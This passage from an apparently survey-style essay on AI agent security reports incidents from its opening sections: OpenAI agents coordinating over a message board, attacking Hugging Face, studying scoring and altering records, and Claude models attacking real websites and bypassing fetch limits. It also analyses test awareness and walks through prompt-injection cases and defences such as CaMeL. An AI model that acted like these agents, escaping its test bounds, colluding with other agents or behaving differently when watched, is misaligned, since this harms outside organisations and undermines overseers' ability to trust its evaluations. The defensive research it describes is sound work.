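Runs of the same task by the same model are likely to be correlated even if the agents never communicate, so a careful tester uses many different tasks. The message board undermined this precaution by connecting agents that had different tasks. METR picked 30 agents at random from its transcripts and found that 9 had received assignments traceable to one coordinating agent. This suggests that the runs were far from independent, but it does not give a value for ρ, because two agents with the same assignment can still get different results. The formula also assumes that every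 pair of runs is equally correlated, but some agents with identical tasks formed their own teams.

Communication between agents also changes what the test measures, and the formula cannot correct for this. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Scores from communicating agents would therefore overstate what one agent can do alone, while scores from properly separated agents would understate what a large group can do together. A company that deploys thousands of agents needs to know both.

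The incident is weaker evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and its training had rewarded some of the same habits. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels to communicate during training, and that the more serious cases became much more common over one training run. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

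### Tests on the live internet

METR has documented dozens of other similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

In some tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The same outside partner had built all of these tests.

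In October 2026, Anthropic published a review of less serious cases, some from tests and some from its staff's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
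- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, but this is hard for outsiders to check because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

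Testing agents on imitation websites protects other people's websites but makes the tests less realistic. Users send agents to live websites, and an agent may behave differently on an imitation. The agent that Chiang and colleagues tested refused far less often on real websites than on imitations. An imitation may also have details that reveal the test, such as a shop having no other customers. But a live website can change between runs, so another tester may be unable to repeat the result.

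Each way of containing an agent during a test limits what testers can learn about it. OpenAI now bars its high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a task needs them. The agent can still read realistic pages, but testers are unlikely to learn from a stored page what it would do with a working form. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that steps in when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents testers from seeing what the model would have done next. Testers also have to count these runs separately, because treating them as ordinary failures would hide the behaviour that matters most.

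### Test awareness

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It weakens the inference from test to use if the model behaves differently when it thinks that somebody is evaluating it. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of the runs. If it does something harmful at rate u in those runs and at rate v in the others, the test measures

a·u + (1 − a)·v

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its test runs, never does harm in those, and does harm in 5 percent of the rest. Its measured rate of harm is 0.5 percent. If it never mistakes real work for a test, and the real work otherwise resembles the tests, its rate in use is 5 percent, ten times the measured rate.

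If u and v are equal, however, the rate is the same in the test and in real use, no matter how often the model recognises the test. A developer can therefore fairly argue that a model's awareness of a test doesn't prove deception, or show that the model behaves differently outside the test. But the developer still needs evidence that u and v are close to show that the test result is accurate.

That evidence is hard to get. Testers can compare the runs in which the model recognised the test with those in which it did not, but the two groups may differ in other ways. A clumsily written scenario, for example, might be easier to recognise both as a test and as harmful. The comparison also gets weaker as models get better at spotting tests. In the invented example, the model fails to recognise the test in only 100 of 1,000 runs, and about five of those would be harmful. Testers who rely on the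 model's written reasoning will also miss the runs in which it recognises the test without mentioning it.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks nothing around it is real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts a test in which an Anthropic research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. During part of the test, it realised it was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise and stopped the attack. This is a single case, but it suggests that a test can overstate harm as well as understate it.

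OpenAI's agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this did not stop most of them. Of 533 agents that were on the message board around the start of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it entirely, according to a passage that a LessWrong reader quoted in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

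### Why capable agents are getting harder to measure

A test can also stop being informative because the agents have become too good at it. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model completes nearly every task in the collection, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a collection that was already nearly saturated even though it had recently been expanded.

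*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results for public models on an updated collection of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimated would take people far longer than the originals. Even much longer tasks may not stay difficult for long, because the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original results. At that pace, it would catch up with tasks four times as long in eight months.

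Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, and each human attempt at a 40-hour task takes a skilled person a full working week. Testers can estimate the time instead, but this makes the time horizon less certain.

Many important tasks have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America describes two that METR tried. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can more easily train models on tasks that a program can check, so rapid progress is most likely there. A time horizon based on such tasks may be a poor guide to how well a model can choose a research direction.

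Safety testers need good measures of ability because an agent that cannot carry out an attack can look the same as one that will not, as with the small models that could not read Base64. A developer who relies on an outdated measure may mistake inability for good behaviour, or assume that a new model is still too weak to do harm. Checking open-ended work also takes expert time. METR's researchers had to score the evaluations that the models designed, and expert scoring would be impractical for the thousands of answers in a typical jailbreak study.

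## Computer-security methods applied to agents

Some defences for agents apply computer-security principles from the 1970s and 1980s, which predate all three paradigms. These defences limit what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks.

### Three older ideas

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires, so an agent that summarises email should not be able to send any. Choosing an agent's tools in advance applies this principle, but it cannot stop an attack that needs the same tools as the user's task.

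Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalized in 1976, tracks data as it moves through a system. Each piece of data carries a label, which spreads as programs copy and combine the data. If a program adds a secret number to a public one, the sum is labeled secret. The system checks labels before any data leaves, so it can let a program read a secret but not publish it. Labels can also record whether data came from a trusted source.

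Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a system folder that also held billing records. A user without access to those records gave the billing file's name as the place to save output, and the compiler overwrote them. An agent makes the same mistake when it forwards its owner's mail because a stranger asked it to in a message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take.

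### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which a visitor's text can only fill blanks in a fixed command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that people who expect a similar fix for prompt injection will protect their systems badly.

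A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, nothing in the model's design marks the recruiter's request as an instruction and the CV as data. Developers try to add this distinction with filters, special training and symbols around outside text. These measures can make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

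He suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and using ordinary software to limit what its output can trigger. One rule he likes came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model reads someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. If the remaining risk is too high, he advises against using a language model for the job.

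Defences inside the model still have some value, and attacks rarely succeeded against the most resistant model in Gray Swan's 2026 competition. But a better attack could succeed more often, whereas a parameterised query gives the same protection whatever the attacker writes.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, puts the missing boundary outside the model. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, traces it to two sources: Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models, and the information-flow research that Denning helped to start. It has four parts:

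1. A planner, which is a language model, reads the user's request and a description of the tools, then writes a short program. It never sees the contents of any email, file or web page.
2. A reader, also a language model, extracts whatever the program asks for from untrusted text, such as a date or an address. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
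4. A set of policies, written in advance for each collection of tools, determines which values may go where. The interpreter checks them before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's email, and one message contains an instruction to send the salary file to a stranger. An ordinary agent may follow it. CaMeL's planner has already written a program that fetches the messages, has the reader summarise them and displays the result. The message can still distort the summary, but it can't make the agent send the file, because the program has no step that sends files.

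The attack is harder to stop when the user's request involves sending something. Suppose the user wants the budget file sent to the address in the latest email about the budget meeting, but a stranger sent that email and put their own address in it.

1. The program fetches the email, and the interpreter labels it as coming from outside.
2. The reader extracts the address, which inherits the label.
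3. The program opens the budget file, which only the user and three colleagues may read.
4. The program tries to send the file to the address. The policy allows a file to go only to people who may already read it, so the interpreter blocks the call.

A filter would find no command in the stranger's email, and the plan doesn't help because the agent follows it exactly. Only the policy prevents the theft, but it would also block the email if an outside accountant had a good reason to ask for the file.

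CaMeL's program resembles a parameterised query. The planner fixes the command first, and untrusted text can only fill the blanks.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) separates two guarantees. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow paths already in the planner's program. Untrusted data can affect which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one, however an attacker words a message. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call. How well this protects the values passed to the tools depends on the policies.

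Neither guarantee covers what the user reads. An email can cause the model that reads it to write a false summary, and no policy applies because the agent calls no tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the planted text appeared in the answer. That may be harmless when the user can see the text is a quotation, but a summary that repeats a false claim as fact could cost somebody money.

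CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its label tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps. In the first, a program reveals a secret by skipping a step. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if a secret balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret when the program makes this change. In a slightly longer version of this program, a high balance leaves the variable unchanged and therefore public, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. The second gap is a retry loop outside the tracked part of the system, which can leak a secret one bit at a time. An attacker would have trouble arranging either leak, because both need an unusual program and the planner writes the program before any attacker's text arrives.

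### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

In their AutoDojo study, Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL on 57 of AgentDojo's user tasks, from the banking, Slack and travel settings. The table gives attack success rates and the share of tasks completed with no attack. Each attack success rate is the higher of the results from AgentDojo's fixed message and AutoDojo's generated attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
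|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL gave the best protection of the ten defences in the study, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. All the successful attacks on it were in the travel setting, so some may be hotel reviews of the kind just described.

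The value of this trade depends on the model. CaMeL eliminated a serious weakness with GPT-4o-mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points but also lowered the task completion rate by 30 points. A developer might still choose it for Haiku, because the low attack success rate without CaMeL is weak evidence that the model would resist attacks nobody has tried.

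CaMeL's security policies account for much of the drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with the policies on and off. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it fell from 34 to 18. Sixteen tasks are too few to give precise figures, but the drop was large with both models.

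The policies also had few attacks left to stop. The attacker succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with the policies off, and in none of the 588 with them on. In about two thirds of the banking cases, the attacker's goal needs a tool call or a file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so the planner's isolation is enough to stop the attack. The policies would have more attacks to stop if the attacker planted a false account number instead of an instruction.

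Two of the five successes came from a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, which let whoever wrote the file control the agent.

### Open-ended tasks, screens and groups of agents

A planner cannot turn every request into a complete program in advance. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in John's latest email about a code repository, the planner cannot write out the steps without reading the email. Every task in AgentDyn needs this kind of replanning. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53 percent.

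CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDyn was also zero, which means little here. Li and colleagues attribute the unfinished tasks to CaMeL's fixed program. Missing policies may also have contributed, since Li and colleagues used CaMeL's published code, and its policies are specific to each setting. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive new policies.

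Security policies are harder to write for a computer-use agent, which operates programs through the screen. A policy can refer to "send email" because its meaning is clear, whereas a click at some point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) therefore kept the isolated planner but dropped the policies. The planner has to anticipate whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

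The resulting agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Attackers could not add steps to its plan, but they could still mislead the model that reads the screen into choosing a harmful branch the planner had written for another purpose. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this to be probabilistic, because it depends on recognising what is on the screen.

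The guarantee can also fail when agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others. The user wanted a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database agent returned the applicants' details along with a planted instruction, which CaMeL correctly treated as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

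Multi-CaMeL is a version of CaMeL that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. Attacks therefore rarely succeeded against CaMeL on each agent in this benchmark, but an attacker who knew of its weakness could target it. Agents using multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

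### Successors in 2026

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to keep source tracking without fixing the agent's steps in advance. Before the task begins, a language model reads only trusted material, mainly the user's request, and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. Ordinary software then records where each text came from, using evidence such as an email's verified sender, and blocks any tool call containing a sensitive value that doesn't appear in an accepted source. The agent can otherwise change its plan as it learns more.

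In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to download a document that Lily linked to in an email, summarise it and send her the summary. DRIFT, a defence that plans from the request alone, guessed Lily's address at the start. It then rejected her real address because it did not match the guess, and the summary went to the guessed address. Another defence, ROPE, accepted the real address because it came from Lily's verified email. A third, PFI, hid email addresses from its planner in a similar task. The planner made up an address, and the agent sent an access key there.

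GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7 percent of AgentDyn tasks with ROPE and 46.7 percent without a defence. With ROPE, attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. The later AutoDojo study, which has the same lead author, reports that ROPE completed 43.3 percent of tasks with the same model and benchmark, and that attacks succeeded up to 2.9 percent of the time. ROPE therefore seems much more useful than CaMeL on open-ended tasks, but its near-perfect security score may not be stable. Its guarantee is also limited, because an attacker may still steer the agent towards the wrong choice among accepted values, and some inputs, such as the wording of an email, are unrestricted.

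ROPE also needs fewer hand-written rules. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list of sensitive inputs and their default rules from the tool descriptions, and the researchers reviewed it. Somebody still has to check that the list is complete, because the guarantee doesn't hold for harmful inputs missing from the list.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that tracks labels, and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no gaps of the kind they found in CaMeL. RANDORI, the agent they built in this language, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policies turned off. Attacks on it succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

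In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. RANDORI lets its planner approve a particular untrusted source in advance, which such a task requires. ROPE never takes a payment's recipient from an ordinary file, so it blocks the attack but also blocks payment of genuine bills. Tracking where a value came from cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file.

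Small models are another problem, because many of these defences rely on the agent's own model to write the program or the rules. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68 percent of cases. Progent, a defence in which the model writes its own permission rules, let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models.

CapLite does not require the model to write any rules or programs. No attack on it succeeded in 13,935 AgentDojo runs, and it completed 29.0 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2 percent for CaMeL. It used 18 percent as many tokens as CaMeL, and fewer than an agent with no defence. Its low token use is unusual, since *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and more tokens.

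### The Agents Rule of Two

Developers can apply some of the same logic without building an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

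If an email assistant reads mail from strangers, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies, a planted message could make it send private mail to an attacker. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it on a test account with no private data, or require a person to approve each message it sends. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

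The rule is easy to check, but each option has a weakness. A trusted friend may forward text from a stranger. Approval depends on people paying attention, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and says the rule supplements least privilege but does not replace it. Neither the rule nor CaMeL prevents a planted message from putting false information in the agent's answer.

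CaMeL gets around Meta's limit of two properties by dividing the properties between its parts. Its planner chooses actions without reading untrusted text, which goes to a separate reader that cannot act. An agent with a single model has no such division, so an assistant that uses private records to answer new customers without supervision would break Meta's rule. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses are hard to fit within the rule, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

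## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The move from image classifiers to chat models and the later move to agents broke different assumptions. The table shows what happened to each of the six.

| Assumption | From image classifiers to chat models | From chat models to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weakened: many companies keep weights private and change models without notice | Weakened further: testers also need a realistic mailbox or file system and reliable records of what the agent did |
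| The attacker's limits | Broke: a jailbreak can be any text, so guarantees for small edits miss rewording | Partly recovered: in prompt injection, the attacker controls only some of what the agent reads |
| The test of success | Broke: a changed label was enough for Counterfit, but a harmful answer needs a judge | Partly recovered: a program can check whether a payment went out |
| The search for attacks | Broke: gradient attacks did badly on text until researchers redesigned them | Still weak: people found attacks that an automated search missed |
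| The unit tested | Weakened: tests of single messages missed attacks that took several turns | Broke: some agents refused in writing and made the forbidden tool call anyway |
| A passive system | Mostly held, although few tests checked | Broke: OpenAI's agents studied the scoring, altered records and helped one another |

Limits on the attacker returned only for prompt injection, since a user who wants an agent to do harm can still type anything. Those limits make CaMeL possible, because it can keep untrusted text away from its planner only when the attacker and the user are different people.

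*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier robustness research with research on language models in terms of objectives, attacks, datasets, access, limits on the attacker and test frameworks. It concludes that language models are harder to study in all six respects. It does not separate agents from chat models, which may be why it doesn't show any of the six becoming easier again.

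### What carried over

Very little code carried over, and researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the pixel limit. Rando and colleagues mention some candidates, such as letting the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix, but most researchers have preferred to study attackers without such limits.

Certificates lost much of their value on text. Even for classifiers, most certification methods could not handle large datasets or needed far more computation, according to Schwinn and colleagues.

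Testers could rank classifiers by robust accuracy alone, but a single score for a language model can mix robustness with the developer's choices about what to train the model to avoid. For example, some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may copy the text without any attack.

Researchers also lost a useful check on their own tests. With classifiers, they could confirm that an attack with no limits always succeeded. Attacks on chat models usually have no limits, yet automated ones still often fail, so Schwinn and colleagues think such checks need rethinking.

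The principles lasted better than the tools. Attacks designed by people who knew how a defence worked exposed weaknesses in defences for agents, as they had in defences for classifiers.

Classifiers trained on a fixed set of weak attacks did not resist stronger ones. This lesson also carried over to language models, where Nasr and colleagues found that training on known jailbreaks and injections did not protect against stronger attacks. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training kept generating new attacks, and then only against the kind of attack used in training.

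Researchers had also learned to expect a detector to have the same weaknesses as the model it protects. Vassilev and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is hard. Nasr and colleagues saw the same pattern in prompt injection filters, and combining several did not stop their attacks.

This lesson may apply less strongly to chat models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that a detector could learn nothing useful from a classifier's output, because a wrong label looks like any other label. A harmful paragraph gives a detector much more information, and filters that read both requests and answers have produced strong results.

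### Harder problems

In their position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues give the fullest technical explanation for the lack of progress. They argue that security problems in machine learning (ML) are now harder to define, solve and evaluate. They divide this claim into seven difficulties and check which ones apply to each of six research areas. Jailbreaks and prompt injection each have six of the difficulties. Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data, has three.

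Machine unlearning is the clearest example of a changed definition. For a classifier, unlearning meant removing the influence of one training example, and exact solutions exist. For a language model, it often means removing a whole subject, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, without damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Even if the model stops producing the information, its weights may still contain it.

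Attackers can also do more than before. Letting an attacker retrain an image classifier would make the contest pointless, because the attacker could ruin its accuracy. But someone who wants harmful information from a language model with public weights has a good reason to retrain it, and may not care if it gets worse at everything else. To prevent this, a developer has to defend against changes to the model as well as to its input. Testing such a defence means searching over the model's weights, which often outnumber the values in an input by a thousand to one.

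*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier version of the paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, made almost the same argument under a milder title. Both versions say that progress has become difficult to track, which is a weaker claim than the new title makes, because a field can make progress that nobody can measure.

The technical explanation fits image classifiers badly. Researchers had a precise problem, an automatic attack and an objective score, and the best robust accuracy still stopped rising. The clear definition helped them detect failed defences, but good defences were still hard to build. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

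It also explains only part of what went wrong with prompt injection defences. Rando and colleagues list defining success as one of the difficulties with prompt injection, but they also write that the attacker's goal is often clear and that AgentDojo can measure success precisely. Developers who tested only against AgentDojo's fixed messages could have kept its scoring and written new messages, as the US AI Safety Institute did.

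CaMeL is another awkward case. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models, because researchers can neither formally define the attacker's aims nor easily limit the attacks. CaMeL avoids both problems by controlling what the agent does with untrusted text. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of Rando's three co-authors, also helped design CaMeL.

### Lessons that researchers did not apply

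In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Nicholas Carlini warned against repeating old mistakes. He said that more than nine thousand papers in ten years had made very limited progress on one small problem, and that alignment was harder and researchers might have less time to solve it. In 2020, the trend in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggested that classifiers would reach about 90 percent by the time of his talk, far above any result on RobustBench even now.

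He advised his audience to choose problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first, and ended by asking them to "please learn from our mistakes". He also thought that attacks matter even to people who worry only about accidents, because if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, chance alone is unlikely to. This is a good argument when the attacker is strong, but the failure of a weak attack gives little reassurance. An agent that pursues a goal of its own may also search for ways around a restriction, as OpenAI's agents did, so it is more like an attacker than like chance.

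Nasr and colleagues think researchers have largely overlooked the lessons of the classifier years. They consider the use of adaptive attacks to test language model defences "strictly *worse*" than it was for classifiers a decade ago. Their own results are good evidence for this, because they broke the 12 defences by adapting known kinds of attack instead of inventing a fundamentally new one.

Schwinn and colleagues largely blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers for the earlier lack of progress. They also expected fewer outsiders to expose bad defences in future, because language models are expensive to run and attacks on them are slow. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published their attacks on the 12 defences, but their team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the prediction may still be right about university researchers without such partners.

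Javier Rando makes a similar complaint about attacks in an essay for ICLR Blogposts. He compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, where teams competed for the highest accuracy on a fixed set of photographs. He writes that too many papers make a small change to a known jailbreak, such as a new fictional scenario, and report a success rate a few points higher. He wants researchers to write new jailbreak papers only if they have a very good reason, such as a previously unknown weakness. As evidence that small improvements add little, he points out that people still test defences with the original greedy coordinate gradient attack rather than its successors.

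But *Claudini* gives a reason to value the successors, because small improvements that did little individually became useful once its agent could try many combinations of them. Such improvements are harder to use when every paper has its own test setup. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tries to solve this by turning published jailbreak papers into code that runs in one common test program.

The evidence of pressure to publish is mostly indirect, such as the number of papers. In January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues reported a search that found more than 5,000 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from 2021 and 2022. Their next edition counted more than 11,354 from 2021 to July 2024. If the two searches were comparable, the rate rose from about 210 papers a month in 2021 and 2022 to about 340 after that. These counts do not show how many authors were new to the field, or whether newcomers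 tested their defences less carefully.

Some of Rando's colleagues told him that even incremental jailbreak papers bring newcomers into the field, and that the larger community's knowledge may eventually lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but wanted those people to work on more promising problems where possible.

Academic incentives cannot explain every weak test. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that reuse fixed lists of prompts, including some from Meta's Llama team and xAI, which do not depend on a conference accepting their work. A likelier reason in such cases is that running a fixed list takes far fewer resources than running an attack designed for each defence.

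Other cases don't fit the idea that researchers ignored what they knew. Most of the classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had already been tested against adaptive attacks, and even Carlini got poor results when he first tried text attacks on Vicuna. No lesson from the classifier years would have made Counterfit's search work on a chatbot. OpenAI's staff missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, but they could have learned nothing from classifier research about test subjects that help one another.

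The critics' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the critics are not independent. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both the Nasr et al. and Rando et al. papers, as well as much of the earlier research on broken defences. In the acknowledgements of the essay, Rando thanks both of them and Stephen Casper, a co-author of the Schwinn et al. paper. People who specialise in breaking defences know a great deal about how defences fail, but they may see more failures than successes.

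### Whether the field failed at all

A more favourable view is that researchers gave up a toy problem to work on real ones, and that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues discuss this view and two related objections to their own position.

Researchers could have invented toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks that change only a few words, but they mostly chose to study attackers who can write anything. Their problems may therefore look harder partly because they are more realistic. Rando and colleagues reply that there are two good reasons for this research, and that researchers should state in each paper which one they are pursuing. Exposing a danger in a real system can be valuable even if "harm" has no exact definition, but scientific understanding requires a narrow, measurable problem. Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving broad problems if researchers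 cannot solve narrow ones.

Schwinn and colleagues also favour narrow problems, but concede that these can give false confidence. Image defences that did well under the pixel limit sometimes failed against simple colour changes, bad weather or printed patches. People later found that putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models of the time, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

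Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole without ever giving that label to a cat, whereas a chat model could refuse to explain how to build a bomb in any context. Rando and colleagues respond that such a ban is hard to define and to test, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions.

Carlini considered a similar argument after his talk. An image may contain a million values that an attacker can adjust continuously, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 tokens. He thought this difference might make text much easier to defend, though not easier to test.

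Companies may also decide that making attacks rare is good enough. They can combine several filters, monitor users and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that it prevents outsiders from testing the system rigorously. They note that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other areas of computer security.

One response to the claim that newer models are harder to attack is that the average case has improved while the worst case has barely changed. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, for example, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rarely worked, but participants still beat it in about a third of the scenarios.

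Much of this disagreement is about whether making attacks harder counts as progress. Nasr and colleagues accept a defence if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can provide, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it within a day. That standard is sensible for a system that must withstand a determined attacker, but too strict for measuring everyday protection against somebody who sends the same message to thousands of mailboxes.

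The replacement of Counterfit with PyRIT fits this favourable view well, because PyRIT let Microsoft test things that classifiers don't have, such as long conversations. Sabre does not fit, because its developers were still working on the old toy problem and tested their defence incorrectly. The prompt injection defences with reported attack success rates near zero don't fit either, because those rates were inaccurate, even though the defences addressed a realistic problem.

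In the GAP study, the leading models often failed to refuse when acting as agents, making forbidden tool calls even when given safety instructions. Tests of jailbreaks in chat would not have revealed this. More realistic tests can create problems of their own, as when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during an evaluation.

### Article 15 and the NIST taxonomy

European law now uses the vocabulary of classifier research. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their protections must cover, where appropriate, data poisoning, model poisoning, "adversarial examples or model evasion", confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, although Willison had named prompt injection in 2022.

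This omission may matter less than it seems, because Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That description fits prompt injection well but jailbreaks less easily, since the person who writes a jailbreak is usually the system's own user.

The larger risk is in how companies show that they comply. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. If those benchmarks follow the article's list of attacks too closely, a company could test for small changes to inputs and never check whether a planted email can take control of its agent. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms to machine learning research.

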